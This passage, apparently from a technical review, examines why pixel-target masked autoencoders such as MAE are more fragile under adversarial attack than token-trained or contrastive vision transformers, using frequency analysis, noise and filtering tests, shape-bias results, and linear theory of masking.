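so the effect depends on how much of that wave the image contained in the first place. Natural images usually contain much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones. Suppose that a low-frequency coefficient is 10 and has a gradient of 0.1, while a high-frequency coefficient is 0.1 and has a gradient of 1. The gradient is ten times larger for the high-frequency wave, but deleting that wave changes the loss by only about 0.1, compared with 1 for the low-frequency wave. An attacker cares about the gradient, since the attacker can add content that the image lacked.

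The low-pass test is therefore better evidence of whether a model relies on fine detail, while the gradient maps are better evidence of its sensitivity to small additions. Huang and colleagues found MAE unusual on both. In comparisons between gradient maps, the pattern within each map is more informative than its overall brightness, because a very confident classifier has small gradients at every frequency.

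### Adding noise at one frequency

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested sensitivity without using gradients. They mainly compared two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, SimMIM with its pixel target and the contrastive MoCo v3. They added random noise from one frequency band at a time to the images and measured how far accuracy fell. *The Shape of Events* (2026) writes the procedure as

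x_noise = x₀ + F⁻¹( F(δ) ⊙ M_f )

Here x₀ is the original image, δ is Gaussian noise, F is the Fourier transform and ⊙ is multiplication coefficient by coefficient. The mask M_f keeps only the noise in a band around frequency f. Park and colleagues measure f from 0 to π, where π is the frequency of a pattern that alternates with every pixel, and their bands are 0.1π wide. On a 224-pixel image, π corresponds to 112 cycles per image width, so each band is about 11 cycles wide. Huang's boundary of 28 cycles lies at 0.25π.

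With frozen encoders and linear classifiers, high-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. After fine-tuning, when every weight can change, SimMIM still lost more accuracy, but the difference was smaller. The fine-tuned result matters more here because Huang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models, so relying on the frozen-encoder results would overstate the difference.

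This test adds noise to the pixels, so it bears directly on image frequency. But its results aren't comparable between papers. *The Shape of Events* reports that changing the band from a square ring to a circular one and halving the noise strength shrank the accuracy drops by roughly two orders of magnitude.

Another group's results conflict with Park and colleagues' explanation. If masked pretraining makes a network depend on high frequencies and contrastive pretraining makes it depend on low ones, MAE should do relatively well under low-frequency noise. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) tested this prediction by using linear models on frozen encoders to segment street scenes. MAE did worse than the other encoders at every noise frequency, and high-frequency noise did not harm the supervised transformer. Frozen MAE features may therefore be fragile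 in general, with no special weakness at high frequencies. Some of the disagreement may arise because the task was segmentation rather than whole-image classification.

How unusual a masked model looks also depends on which supervised model it is compared with. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) used a related test that adds one wave at a time and plots the error rate for each frequency. Using this test, *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found an ordinary ViT-B highly sensitive to high-frequency noise. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found a vision transformer robust at most frequencies and suggested its larger pretraining dataset as one reason. The 2022 paper's plot covers a square of 63×63 frequencies around zero, so it stops at 31 cycles per image width along each axis. Most of what that paper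 calls high frequency would therefore count as low under Huang's boundary.

Noise tests and filtering tests can disagree because noise adds misleading content, while a filter removes real content. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two give different results in humans. For SimMIM, only the noise result is available. For MAE, the low-pass and noise results come from different groups, one using fine-tuned models and the other frozen encoders.

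### Shape and texture

Park and colleagues also tested their models on Stylized ImageNet, where style transfer replaces each photograph's texture but largely keeps the shapes. A classifier that recognises cats by their fur will fail on a cat with the texture of an oil painting. With frozen encoders, MoCo relied more on shape than a supervised model did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. Fine-tuning again narrowed the gap but kept the models in the same order.

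Texture is an imperfect measure of high-frequency content. *PixMIM* (2023) describes repeated textures as high-frequency content that is usually independent of object shape, and argues that MAE's pixel target biases the model toward texture. But a zebra's stripes may repeat every 20 pixels, or about 11 cycles per image width, which is well within Huang's low-frequency range. The sharp outline of a cup contains high frequencies even though it is part of the cup's shape.

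Subramanian and colleagues compared the range of frequencies at which noise harms recognition with shape bias in 76 networks. They measured shape bias with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, by counting how often each network chose the shape. The width of the frequency range explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and networks with narrower ranges had a stronger shape bias. Adding the range's centre and the peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. About half of the variation therefore has other sources, and a texture-biased network need not rely on high frequencies.

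The shape-bias score also has problems. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised the scores, even though the object's silhouette, and so the shape information, had not changed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found no clear shape preference in a group of large image-and-text models with the standard images, but consistently found one with a redesigned test.

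Differences in image augmentation may also explain some of the gap between SimMIM and MoCo. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in these networks, training with colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduces texture bias, while random cropping increases it. Contrastive methods depend on such strong augmentation, while masked methods commonly use little more than random crops. Huang and colleagues suggest that augmentation explains MoCo v3's better adversarial robustness. The shape and texture results are therefore weak evidence about reconstruction targets, especially because Park and colleagues did not report them for BEiT or any other token-trained model.

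### Image frequency and token-grid frequency

Park and colleagues also drew on the network's internal features when they described masked pretraining as using high frequencies. They applied the Fourier transform across the 14×14 grid of patch vectors after each layer and subtracted the log amplitude at the lowest frequency from the log amplitude at the highest. A larger result means the vectors change more sharply from one patch to the next.

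This is a different quantity from image frequency. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so a grid 14 patches wide cannot represent more than 7 cycles per image width. The scales compare as follows:

| Scale | Cycles per image width | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest variation across a 14×14 patch grid | 7 | 32 pixels |
| Boundary between low and medium frequency for Huang and colleagues | 28 | 8 pixels |
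| Lower limit of the high frequencies kept by Bensaid and colleagues | 32 | 7 pixels |
| Fastest variation between pixels | 112 | 2 pixels |

Even the highest token-grid frequency is only a quarter of Huang's boundary. A fabric whose weave repeats exactly every 4 pixels has a high image frequency of 56 cycles. Each 16-pixel patch contains the same four repeats, so all the patches give the network the same input apart from their position information, and the token-grid frequency can be zero. A smooth wave that repeats every 32 pixels has a low image frequency, but if its crests and troughs fall in alternate patches, the patch vectors alternate at the highest frequency the grid allows.

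High-frequency amplitude across the token grid doesn't directly confirm that a network relies on fine pixel detail, because it may instead reflect sharper boundaries between objects. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes a modified MAE with more high-frequency amplitude than the original, and interprets this as a finer grouping of patches with tighter boundaries.

Within that limit, the feature results show that layers differ in how they process fine detail. SimMIM's features had more high-frequency amplitude than MoCo's, but this amplitude fell over SimMIM's last four layers. Park and colleagues suggest that these layers act as a decoder, since SimMIM has no separate one. They also examined MAE's encoder and decoder with no patches hidden. The encoder's later layers, except the last, kept their high frequencies, while the decoder emphasised low ones. They connect the decoder's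 emphasis on low frequencies with the blurred images it produces.

MAE's encoder, the only part kept for fine-tuning, has features that vary more from patch to patch than the decoder's. This fits Huang's account, but the same caution about scale applies. After fine-tuning, SimMIM still had more high-frequency amplitude than MoCo, though its later layers shifted towards low frequencies and the gap narrowed.

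Two papers extend this kind of measurement to newer encoders. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) found markedly different token-grid spectra in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised transformer, and attributes the differences mainly to architecture and pretraining rather than to the particular image. *Beyond Compression* (2026) connects the two kinds of frequency more directly by testing how well a linear model can recover an image's frequency content from the features. In DINOv2, gathering patch information into the class token makes that content harder to recover, while CLIP's final projection leaves it almost unchanged. The same test on MAE and BEiT would show whether a pixel target leaves more fine detail in the features.

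### How much could come from masking itself?

Park and colleagues include a token-trained model, BEiT, in one comparison. They measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws information from, weighted by attention strength. SimMIM, MAE and BEiT all had shorter distances than MoCo v3 and two other contrastive or related methods. BEiT thus attends about as locally as the pixel-trained models, even though it predicts codebook indices.

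Masking may therefore account for part of the difference between SimMIM and MoCo in the noise and texture tests, whatever the reconstruction target. It is less likely to explain Huang's low-pass result, in which MAE did worse than BEiT although both learned by masked prediction. Local attention is also only loosely related to image frequency. A layer can combine neighbouring patches and respond to a smooth change of colour across them, or attend to distant patches and compare their fine texture.

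The masking ratio can change what a network uses even if the target stays the same. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) measured shape bias in MAE models that all predicted pixels but were pretrained with different masking ratios. The score nearly doubled from 0.135 with 10% of the patches hidden to 0.255 with 25%, hardly changed at 50% (0.246) and 75% (0.256), and fell to 0.201 at 90%. BEiT's ratio of about 40% and MAE's 75% both lie in the range where the score hardly changed. By this measure, at least, the different masking ratios are unlikely to explain why MAE relies more on fine detail than BEiT.

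## Why would predicting pixels teach a network fine detail?

Raw pixels contain the main content of an image, mostly at low frequencies, along with local textures and noise that people don't need to recognise the subject. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that a network trained to fit pixel values uses part of its capacity on those details, and so comes to concentrate on medium and high frequencies. Their filtering and gradient tests found that MAE relies unusually heavily on fine detail, but did not measure the mechanism that produces this reliance.

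The idea that predicting pixels teaches fine detail is older than the robustness result. In 2021, Bao and colleagues justified BEiT's codebook by arguing that recovering pixels pushes a model towards short-range dependencies and high-frequency details, which tokens summarise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) already describe this bias as known in *Improving Pixel-based MIM by Reducing Wasted Modeling Capability*. Yet the mathematics of squared error gives a good reason to expect the opposite.

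### Pixel error, frequency by frequency

Let e be the difference between the predicted image and the true one, and E its Fourier transform. Parseval's identity states that

Σ_{h,w} |e(h, w)|² = (1/HW) · Σ_{u,v} |E(u, v)|²

The squared pixel error is therefore a sum of squared errors, one for each frequency, all weighted equally. A network lowers the loss most by accurately predicting the frequencies where images have the most power.

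For example, a row of four pixels with values 124, 96, 84 and 96 is the sum of an average of 100, a slow wave that rises and falls by 20, and a pixel-to-pixel alternation of 4 up and down. A network that predicts 100 for every pixel has a squared error of 24² + 4² + 16² + 4² = 864. Adding the slow wave to the prediction removes 800 of this error, or 93%, and adding the alternation removes the other 64.

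Photographs have a similar imbalance. In a common approximation, power falls with the square of frequency, so a wave of 7 cycles per image width has 64 times the power of one of 56 cycles. There are more waves at higher frequencies, which offsets part of the difference. For a 224×224-pixel image, leaving out the average brightness, this approximation puts about 70% of the variance in the 5% of Fourier coefficients below 28 cycles, Huang's boundary between low and medium frequencies. Karimi Monsefi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* that image compression exploits the same concentration, since the largest coefficients carry most of the visual information and a compressor can discard the rest.

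Learning the remaining 30% would still reduce the network's squared error, but the network learns it late. When gradient descent trains a linear model to copy its input, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction, so the 56-cycle wave needs 64 times as many steps as the 7-cycle wave. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) reports the same order in non-linear autoencoders, where the directions of highest variance appeared in the reconstructions first and those of lowest variance much later.

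They also measured how useful each kind of content is for classification. From TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, they computed the principal components, which are patterns sorted by how much of the pixel variance they explain. In photographs the leading ones are mostly smooth. A small convolutional network reached 45% accuracy when they trained and tested it on images rebuilt from the leading components, which hold 90% of the variance. With only the last components, which hold 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap a little, since the shares add up to 110%.)

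These results conflict with part of Huang's account, because they show that fine detail can help a network tell classes apart and that plain reconstruction has trouble learning it. They are compatible with other parts. An autoencoder with enough capacity and training eventually captures the low-variance content, which Balestriero and LeCun suggest is why MAE needs such long training. Kaiming He and colleagues saw the accuracy of the frozen encoder still rising after 1,600 epochs. If late-learned detail causes the weakness under attack, MAE should become easier to fool as pretraining continues. Attacking models pretrained for different lengths of time, but fine-tuned the same way, would test this.

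### What per-patch normalisation changes

The calculation so far applies to plain pixels. The normalised target that Huang and colleagues describe for MAE gives more weight to fine detail and, in a different way, to faint detail.

Subtracting each patch's mean removes coarse content. A 16-pixel patch is one fourteenth of the image's width, so a wave with fewer than 14 cycles across the image doesn't complete a cycle within the patch. It appears there mainly as a constant level plus a gentle slope, and subtracting the mean removes the constant level. If power falls with the square of frequency, the patch means hold roughly 40% of the image's variance, and removing them raises the share of the target's variance above 28 cycles per image from about 30% to about half.

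Dividing by the patch's standard deviation σ changes how much each patch counts. If the network's output is converted back to pixel values, an error of e in one pixel adds e²/σ² to the loss. Take an error of 5 brightness levels in two patches, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the other with 50:

| Patch | Standard deviation | Plain squared error | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
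| Nearly even sky | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| High-contrast fur | 50 | 25 | 0.01 |

The same error counts 100 times more in the sky. The division moves weight from high-contrast patches to low-contrast ones, where the remaining variation may be a slow gradient, a faint texture or sensor noise. It doesn't favour fine detail within a patch, because it treats all frequencies there alike. Training this way rewards a network more for picking up faint signals, and adversarial perturbations are also faint.

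Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SimMIM predicts colour values without it, and Park and colleagues still found SimMIM more sensitive to high-frequency noise than MoCo v3. Researchers could easily measure how much normalisation contributes to MAE's weakness by attacking two MAE models that differ only in this step.

### Detail that the visible patches cannot predict

The amount of fine detail in the target overstates how much the encoder can learn from it. Let y be the content of the hidden patches, v the visible patches and ŷ the prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

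𝔼‖y − ŷ‖² = 𝔼‖y − 𝔼[y | v]‖² + 𝔼‖𝔼[y | v] − ŷ‖²

Here 𝔼[y | v] is the average of the hidden contents compatible with what is visible. The first term does not depend on the network, so training can reduce only the second. Suppose a hidden pixel in a lawn is equally likely to have a brightness of 80 or 120, depending on where a blade of grass lies. The best prediction is 100, and its expected squared error is 400, which no network can improve on. Across a patch of grass, the best prediction is a smooth green. The best prediction therefore blurs any fine detail that the visible part of the image doesn't determine, and that detail contributes nothing, on average, to the encoder's gradient.

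Experiments with masking patterns by He and colleagues fit this account. Compared with random masking, hiding 75% of the patches in large blocks raised the training loss and made the reconstructions blurrier. Keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid, which gave every hidden patch a visible neighbour, lowered the loss and made the reconstructions sharper. Random masking still produced the best features, with 84.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84.0% for the grid and 82.8% for the blocks. The grid version presumably learned to predict the most fine detail, so on Huang's hypothesis it should be the easiest of the three to fool.

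### Variance and correlation

Two recent theories describe mathematically what masking adds. Both analyse simplified autoencoders that have only linear layers.

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, consider an autoencoder that may keep only one direction r from its input. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the pixels and ρ as the share hidden, the gain from keeping r is proportional to

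- rᵀ Σ r without masking
- ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ (Σ − diag Σ) r with masking

The diagonal of Σ holds each pixel's own variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between different pixels. Plain reconstruction thus rewards variance, while masked prediction rewards correlations between pixels, because a hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself. (The full loss also contains a penalty term, which discourages reliance on noisy inputs.)

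A three-pixel example shows how masking changes what an autoencoder learns. The first two pixels each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and the third is pure noise with a variance of 10. Without masking, keeping the noisy pixel reduces the reconstruction error by 10, while keeping the pattern shared by the first two reduces it by 3, so an autoencoder that can keep only one keeps the noise. With masking, keeping the noisy pixel doesn't reduce the error at all, while keeping the shared pattern reduces it by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of pixels hidden, or about 0.19 when 75% are hidden. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for noise that is uneven in a suitable way: masked training finds the shared pattern once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of pixels, while plain reconstruction fails at every fixed multiple.

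This rules out one item on Huang's list. The encoder cannot learn noise that is independent from pixel to pixel from a pixel target, even though the target contains that noise and normalisation magnifies it. The encoder could still learn textures, because their pixels are correlated.

Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, work with whole patches. For data X, a linear encoder A, a linear decoder B and a masking ratio m, they show that the average loss over all masks is

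‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

The matrix G contains only the correlations within patches. The first term is close to ordinary reconstruction, and the second penalises the network for relying on pixels in the same patch as the one it predicts. This loss covers all the patches, whereas MAE's covers only the hidden ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the masked model used more distant pixels than a plain autoencoder or one trained to remove Gaussian noise. The distance grew with the masking ratio and the patch size. In simulated data with strong correlations between neighbours, the encoder gave most weight to the pixels at the edges of patches, since those best predict the next patch.

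Bao and colleagues expected pixel prediction to favour short-range dependencies, but this theory predicts that heavy masking favours long-range ones. Pixels in a slow gradient are correlated across many patches, while in an irregular texture the correlations fade within a few pixels. Masked prediction should therefore favour coarse content even more strongly than plain reconstruction does, which makes a preference for fine detail harder to explain. Long edges and regular patterns such as brickwork are exceptions, because their fine detail continues from one patch to the next.

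The theories don't fully describe vision transformers. Bisulco and colleagues point out that a linear model uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while a vision transformer can combine many visible pieces to infer where a contour must run. Their linear models also compress the image into fewer numbers than it contains, which a vision transformer doesn't have to do. Given the linear analysis, a pixel target most plausibly teaches structured detail, which a larger network can infer.

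### Changing MAE's target

He and colleagues varied the target while leaving the rest of MAE unchanged. These are their results for ViT-L after 800 epochs of pretraining:

| Target | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pixels | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Pixels with per-patch normalisation | 85.4% | 73.9% |
| 96 leading principal components of the patch | 84.6% | 72.3% |
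| Codebook indices, as in BEiT | 85.3% | 71.6% |

A patch has 768 numbers, and the third target keeps an eighth as many. The leading components it keeps are smooth, so predicting them is much like predicting a blurred patch. Accuracy fell slightly with this target, whereas normalisation, which strengthens local contrast, raised it. He and colleagues conclude from both results that high-frequency components are useful in their method.

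That conclusion weakly supports one step of Huang's explanation, that fine detail in the target has some effect on the encoder that lasts through fine-tuning. Predicting principal components lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points after fine-tuning. Normalisation also removes the means and reweights the patches, so its benefit may have little to do with frequency. He and colleagues compared the targets by accuracy and did not attack the models.

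The comparison with tokens is evidence that predicting pixels does not cause a general loss of capacity. Tokens had no advantage over normalised pixels after fine-tuning, and He and colleagues found the same for smaller and larger models and for object detection and segmentation. In BEiT, however, replacing tokens with pixels lowered the accuracy of ViT-B by 1.8 points. The decoder probably explains the difference. He and colleagues argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. In MAE these layers are in the decoder, which is discarded after pretraining, whereas BEiT's encoder has to do the reconstruction itself. When they shortened MAE's decoder from eight blocks to one, accuracy with a frozen encoder fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed (84.9% and 84.8%). Much of the capacity that MAE uses to predict pixels may therefore be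 in the decoder, which is absent when the model is attacked.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues pass low-level features from the encoder's shallow layers directly to the reconstruction, so the deeper layers have less need to carry fine detail. This made MAE learn faster and improved its results on several tasks, which suggests that reconstruction takes up some of the encoder's capacity in the original MAE.

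### Removing fine detail from the target

*PixMIM* applies the obvious remedy. It passes the whole image through a low-pass filter with a radius of 40 cycles and uses the result as the pixel target, while the encoder still receives unfiltered patches. The filter keeps about 10% of the Fourier coefficients and removes waves that repeat faster than every 5.6 pixels. For a ViT-B pretrained for 300 epochs, the filter alone had these effects:

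| Filter radius | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with a frozen encoder | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.8% | 61.5% | 43.9 |
| 30 | 82.9% | 62.5% | 44.6 |
| 40 | 82.8% | 62.7% | 45.3 |
| 50 | 82.8% | 61.8% | 44.8 |

Removing fine detail from the target helped the frozen encoder here but hurt it in He and colleagues' test with principal components. Both targets keep a similar share of the numbers, so that share alone cannot explain the different results. The tests also differ in model size and training length, and one filters the whole image while the other works patch by patch. In both tests, removing fine detail had little effect on fine-tuned accuracy.

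*PixMIM* also compares how accurately the networks reconstruct each frequency band, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. In its usual form this is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. A high value at high frequencies does not by itself show that MAE has learned them. If a band contributes only 3 brightness levels of variation, a network that predicts nothing in that band still scores 38.6 decibels. In a low-frequency band with 50 levels of variation, a network with an error of 10 has captured 96% of the variance and scores only 28.1. The comparison within each band is more informative. Over 50,000 images, training with the filter (and with gentler cropping) clearly lowered the score at high frequencies and slightly raised it at low ones. The ordinary MAE must therefore predict some real fine detail, which the argument about blur left open.

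The full version of *PixMIM*, which combines the filtered target with the gentler cropping, relied more on shape than MAE did. It was also more robust to changes in the kind of image, with a mean corruption error of 49.9 on ImageNet-C (51.7 for MAE) and an accuracy of 37.1% on ImageNet-A (35.9% for MAE). ImageNet-A, sometimes called ImageNet-Adversarial, doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, because it consists of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. The cropping may also account for part of these gains. Still, the filtered target is the most direct way to test Huang's hypothesis, because it changes only the fine detail in what the network predicts. If the hypothesis is right, an MAE with this target and no other change should lose less accuracy under AutoAttack.

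### What a codebook discards

With a token target, the loss does not measure some differences between patches, because all image regions nearest to the same codebook entry have the same target. Two photographs of the same bark, one with more sensor noise, differ in almost every pixel value but will often share an index. But a region close to the border between two entries can change its index after a small change in its pixels.

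Tokens also let a network represent uncertainty differently. In the lawn example, a pixel-trained network has to predict the average of the two possibilities, a blur that matches neither. A token-trained network can keep both sharp alternatives by giving each of two indices a probability of one half, so the token target is not simply a coarser version of the pixel target.

Which details survive depends on how the tokenizer was trained. BEiT's tokenizer comes from the image generator DALL-E, whose developers trained it on 250 million images. According to Dong and colleagues, its loss compared the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel. A codebook with only 8,192 entries lowers that error most by encoding coarse colours and shapes, for the reason that Parseval's identity gives. The perceptual penalty that Dong and colleagues add for PeCo's tokenizer, which they trained on ImageNet-1k,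 is

λ · Σ_l ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖² / (C_l H_l W_l)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt image, f_l(x) is the output of layer l of a vision transformer pretrained with MoCo v3, and the denominator is the number of values in that output. The constant λ weights this penalty relative to the pixel error. Images rebuilt with the penalty look closer to the originals even where their pixel error is higher. A linear classifier is also much more accurate on the resulting tokens, which is why Dong and colleagues call them more semantic.

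A more semantic target can still contain fine detail. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty partly because it is sensitive to blur, so PeCo's codebook may preserve more texture than BEiT's. If fine detail in the target makes a model fragile, PeCo should be easier to fool than BEiT. Results under PGD contradict this prediction at both l∞ budgets. Results under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, agree with it at 0.5/255 and at both l2 budgets, though the differences are small. Comparing the frequency content of images rebuilt by the two tokenizers would show whether PeCo's preserves more texture.

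### Reading fine detail and predicting it

An encoder can also come to rely on fine detail in its input, whatever it has to predict, because the visible patches in masked pretraining are sharp. For example, it can use the fine texture of fur in a visible patch to make a coarse prediction, such as that the hidden patch beside it is brown.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that networks can learn this way. They removed all frequencies below 16 cycles from the input and trained a ViT-B to predict them from the remaining fine detail. After fine-tuning, the network reached 82.3% accuracy, about the same as one that learned to predict high frequencies from low ones (82.4%). A network that reconstructed unaltered images reached only 76.5%. But the BEiT and PeCo encoders receive patches as sharp as MAE's, so learning from fine detail in the input cannot by itself explain why MAE is the most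 fragile of the three.

Xie and colleagues' attack results are a more serious problem for Huang's explanation. One of their networks was trained to restore full-resolution images from low-resolution copies. Lowering the resolution mainly removes high frequencies, so this training targeted fine detail more directly than MAE's does. Their default loss also adds up the errors at each frequency without squaring them, which gives fine detail more influence than squared pixel error would. An error of 100 at a low frequency counts 100 times as much as an error of 1 at a high frequency, instead of 10,000 times. Yet the network did about as well under PGD as the supervised model, and far better than MAE. Its input was always a blurred version of the whole image, with no missing patches to fill in. Learning to predict fine detail is therefore not enough to make a network as fragile as MAE, and if the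 pixel target is responsible, it must act in combination with the masking.

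## Why would reliance on fine detail make a model easier to attack?

Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks on natural images mostly add medium- and high-frequency content, though they note that this depends on the dataset. If MAE does rely unusually heavily on fine detail, whatever the cause, such attacks would disturb the content it relies on most. This argument needs separate support for the claims that using fine detail makes a classifier fragile and that attacks lie mainly at medium and high frequencies.

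### A fixed budget against a fading signal

In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so a wave's amplitude falls roughly as one over its frequency. A wave with 64 cycles per image width has about one sixteenth of the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles. An attacker, however, can put all of an l2 budget at any frequency. If the 4-cycle wave has a coefficient of 16 and the 64-cycle wave a coefficient of 1, a budget of 1 can lower the first from 16 to 15 or erase the second, so the same perturbation is 16 times larger relative to the signal at the higher frequency.

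The effect on a classifier depends on how strongly it responds to each wave. Let m(x) be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier makes an error once m falls below zero. For a small change δ, the margin is roughly linear:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + wᵀδ

Here w is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. Under an l∞ budget, the attacker does the most damage by moving every colour value by ε against the sign of its weight, so δ = −ε · sign(w). The margin then falls by

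ε · Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

Under an l2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives wᵀδ ≥ −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points directly against the gradient. The best perturbation is therefore δ = −ε · w/‖w‖₂, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. This perturbation is a constant multiple of the gradient, so it has the same spectrum.

The smallest change that causes an error follows from setting the margin to zero:

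- m(x) / ‖w‖₁ for the l∞ distance
- m(x) / ‖w‖₂ for the l2 distance

Neither expression contains frequency. By Parseval's identity, ‖w‖₂ depends only on the sum of the squared gradient over all frequencies. Suppose one model's gradient is 3 at low frequencies and 4 at high ones, for a total length of 5, and another's is 8 and 6, for a length of 10. High frequencies hold 64% of the squared gradient in the first model and 36% in the second, but with equal margins, the second fails at half the first model's budget. How easily a model is fooled therefore depends on the total size of its gradient relative to its margin. A larger share of high-frequency sensitivity, which Huang's gradient maps show for MAE, doesn't by itself make a model easier to fool.

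### When fine detail is expensive

Reliance on fine detail can still enlarge the gradient. In a linear classifier, each wave adds its coefficient times its weight to the margin, so a faint wave needs a large weight to contribute much. The table below shows a classifier that must reach a margin of 16 using the two waves above, whose coefficients are 16 and 1.

| Share of the margin from the 64-cycle wave | Weight on the 4-cycle wave | Weight on the 64-cycle wave | Smallest l2 change that causes an error |
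|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 16 | 1 |

If a model gets a tenth of its margin from the faint wave, the distance to an error falls by nearly half. This is the best case for Huang's argument, but it depends on two simplifications.

The first assumption, that the coarse wave distinguishes the classes, can fail. Two dog breeds may share their colours and outline and differ only in coat texture. The coarse waves are then strong but nearly the same for both breeds, so a classifier has to use the fine ones. The usefulness of each frequency depends on how much the classes differ there, and that difference needn't fall as one over frequency.

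The calculation also assumes that the classifier uses only one fine wave. There are 256 times as many waves between 64 and 112 cycles as between 4 and 7 cycles. If a classifier draws its margin of 16 evenly from 256 fine waves, each with a coefficient of 1, each wave needs a weight of only 1/16. The gradient then has a length of 1, and the smallest harmful change is 16, the same as with the single coarse wave. Reliance on fine detail therefore makes a network easier to attack mainly when the network depends on a few faint patterns. Nobody seems to have measured how widely MAE spreads its reliance across such patterns.

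### Suppressing fine detail in convolutional networks

Experiments on convolutional networks support the idea that fine detail matters for accuracy, but they give only weak evidence that ignoring it makes a network robust. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 images into low and high frequencies at a radius of 12 cycles. It shows eight images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low ones, even though the low-frequency versions look almost like the originals to a person. Eight examples don't establish how often this happens. Networks trained only on the low frequencies reached 75.2% accuracy on unfiltered images, while those trained only on the high frequencies reached 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes.

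Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off. If a classifier labels an image correctly but mislabels it once the high frequencies are removed, it cannot be robust on that image against an attacker whose budget is large enough to remove them. Huang's budgets are much too small to do this. In a photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the content above 28 cycles typically amounts to about 27 levels per pixel, while an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can change each value by at most one level. Such an attack succeeds by adding a faint pattern to which the network responds strongly, leaving the photograph's fine detail almost intact.

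To test the link with robustness, the same researchers smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer by adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours, which weakens the response to high frequencies. These are the accuracies without smoothing and with the strongest smoothing:

| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
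| Normal training, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the normally trained network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget by 8.3 points. Even that gain is doubtful, because tripling the budget lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by less than a point, and a stable classifier should lose much more when the attacker can make larger changes. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, and the researchers did not run AutoAttack. At the smaller budget, adversarial training improved robustness far more than smoothing did, so its benefit there cannot come only from the first layer responding less to fine detail.

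*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* shows that making a network more robust to one kind of image corruption can make it less robust to another. On randomly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a normally trained network had 67.7% accuracy under shot noise, which is strong at high frequencies, and 90.0% under fog, which is mostly low-frequency. Adversarial training raised accuracy under noise to 82.8% but lowered it under fog to 72.6%. Placing a low-pass filter in front of the network had smaller effects in the same directions (74.5% and 81.9%). The paper argues that compression and other methods that discard fine detail are likely to fail against a determined attacker, because the attacker can choose frequencies where the network is still weak.

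Frequency didn't predict every result there, either. Training on noise with the same average spectrum as fog reduced the network's accuracy on real fog, from 74.3% to 46.3% for the thickest fog. Two kinds of image corruption can have the same power at every frequency and still differ in how those frequencies combine into patterns.

### Are attacks mainly high-frequency?

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) points out that papers on this question seem to contradict one another. Some report that networks are most vulnerable at high frequencies, while others report successful low-frequency attacks. Part of the disagreement comes from what "mainly high-frequency" means. Even a perturbation with equal power at every frequency has about 95% of its energy above Huang's boundary of 28 cycles. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*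 describes PGD perturbations against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network as spread evenly over the spectrum, which makes them high-frequency only in comparison with photographs.

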